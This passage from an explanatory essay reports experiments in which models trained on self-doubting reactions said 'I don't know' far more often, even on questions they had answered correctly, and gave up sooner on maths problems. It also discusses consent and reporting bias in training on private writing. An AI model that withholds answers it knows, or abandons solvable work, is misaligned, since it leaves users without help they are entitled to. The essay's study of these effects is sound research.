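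The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each question, one for each belief. On kinds of question the training had not covered, such as how to explain an event, the models chose the reply that matched their trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance.

#### More "I don't know", fewer right answers

The belief also affected tasks that had nothing to do with feelings. The researchers took 817 factual multiple-choice questions and added "I don't know" as an option. Without this option, the copies trained to feel incapable and those trained to feel capable were about equally accurate. With it, they differed even on questions that both had answered correctly:

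| Model | "I don't know", trained to feel incapable | "I don't know", trained to feel capable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (three training runs) | 9.8% to 12.9% | 3.1% to 4.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% |

Both copies of Qwen3-8B had answered the same 461 questions correctly. At these rates, the copy that felt incapable would lose about 94 of those right answers, and the one that felt capable about 17. The phrase "I don't know" appeared in only four of the 343 reactions used to train the first copy, so it was probably not repeating a phrase it had seen often.

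This is good evidence that a small amount of first-person text can change how readily a model admits ignorance. But the models became less willing to answer even though they knew as much as before. A model's doubt is useful when it is mainly about wrong answers, and general self-doubt does not guarantee that. A developer who saw only the increase in "I don't know" answers might think the model had become better calibrated.

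In another test, the researchers told the models that their answers to 100 mathematics problems were wrong. Copies trained to feel incapable were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop instead of trying again than copies trained to feel capable. In the Llama and Gemma models, feeling worthless had nearly as large an effect, so the cause may have been general gloom rather than doubt about ability. Giving up more readily also doesn't show better judgement about a failing plan, since a discouraged model may abandon problems it could have solved.

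Both tests compare a negative belief with its opposite, so part of each gap could come from unusual boldness in the copies given the belief that they were capable. Wu and colleagues also produced the effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model without any training, by describing the belief in the prompt. The models could evidently already imitate a person with little confidence fairly well, so their corpora can't have lacked all text of this kind.

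Reading about other people might also shape a model's dispositions. When the researchers presented the same reactions as the thoughts of someone called Sam, the models' answers about themselves still shifted at least three-quarters as much. A memoir or novel might have a similar influence. But the shift was less specific when the researchers mixed in reactions that came from a different belief. Web text mixes the beliefs of millions of people, so it should pull a model much less firmly in any one direction.

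### Consent to the use of private text

The situations in Wu and colleagues' training data came from clinical cases that a psychiatrist recalled. The researchers removed anything that could identify a patient, and GPT-4o wrote the reactions, so the models never saw a patient's own words. This protects patients much better than training on therapy notes would, but someone might still recognise their own story, and anonymising a case does not replace the patient's permission.

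Using model-generated text also limits what the data can contain. GPT-4o learned how people express self-doubt largely from text they were willing to publish. If published doubt differs from private doubt, its imitations will probably differ in the same way. The same problem affects the thoughts GPT-4o-mini reconstructed and the stories Anthropic generated. A developer who wants to know what people leave out would need some text that people actually withheld.

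The obvious sources are deleted drafts, private messages and internal memos, but the author's permission may not be enough to use them. An engineer's frank account of a failed project may blame a colleague, and a message about a marriage involves both spouses. Permission is also hard to withdraw, because deleting a message from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has learned from it, and retraining the model could be very expensive.

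MIRI avoided most of these difficulties when it offered to pay authors to write down their thinking specifically for training. But people who know that strangers will read their thoughts may tidy them up, just as Facebook users drop posts because of who might read them. If companies began to collect private drafts, people might become more guarded in those too.

Asking permission would also affect which admissions a developer receives. Suppose that half of the people who made a trivial mistake agree to share what they wrote about it, but only a tenth of those who made a serious one do. The ratio of serious to trivial mistakes in the collection would then be a fifth of what it was in the original private writing. Even a careful and ethical collection of private text would therefore have its own reporting bias, though perhaps a smaller one than the web has.
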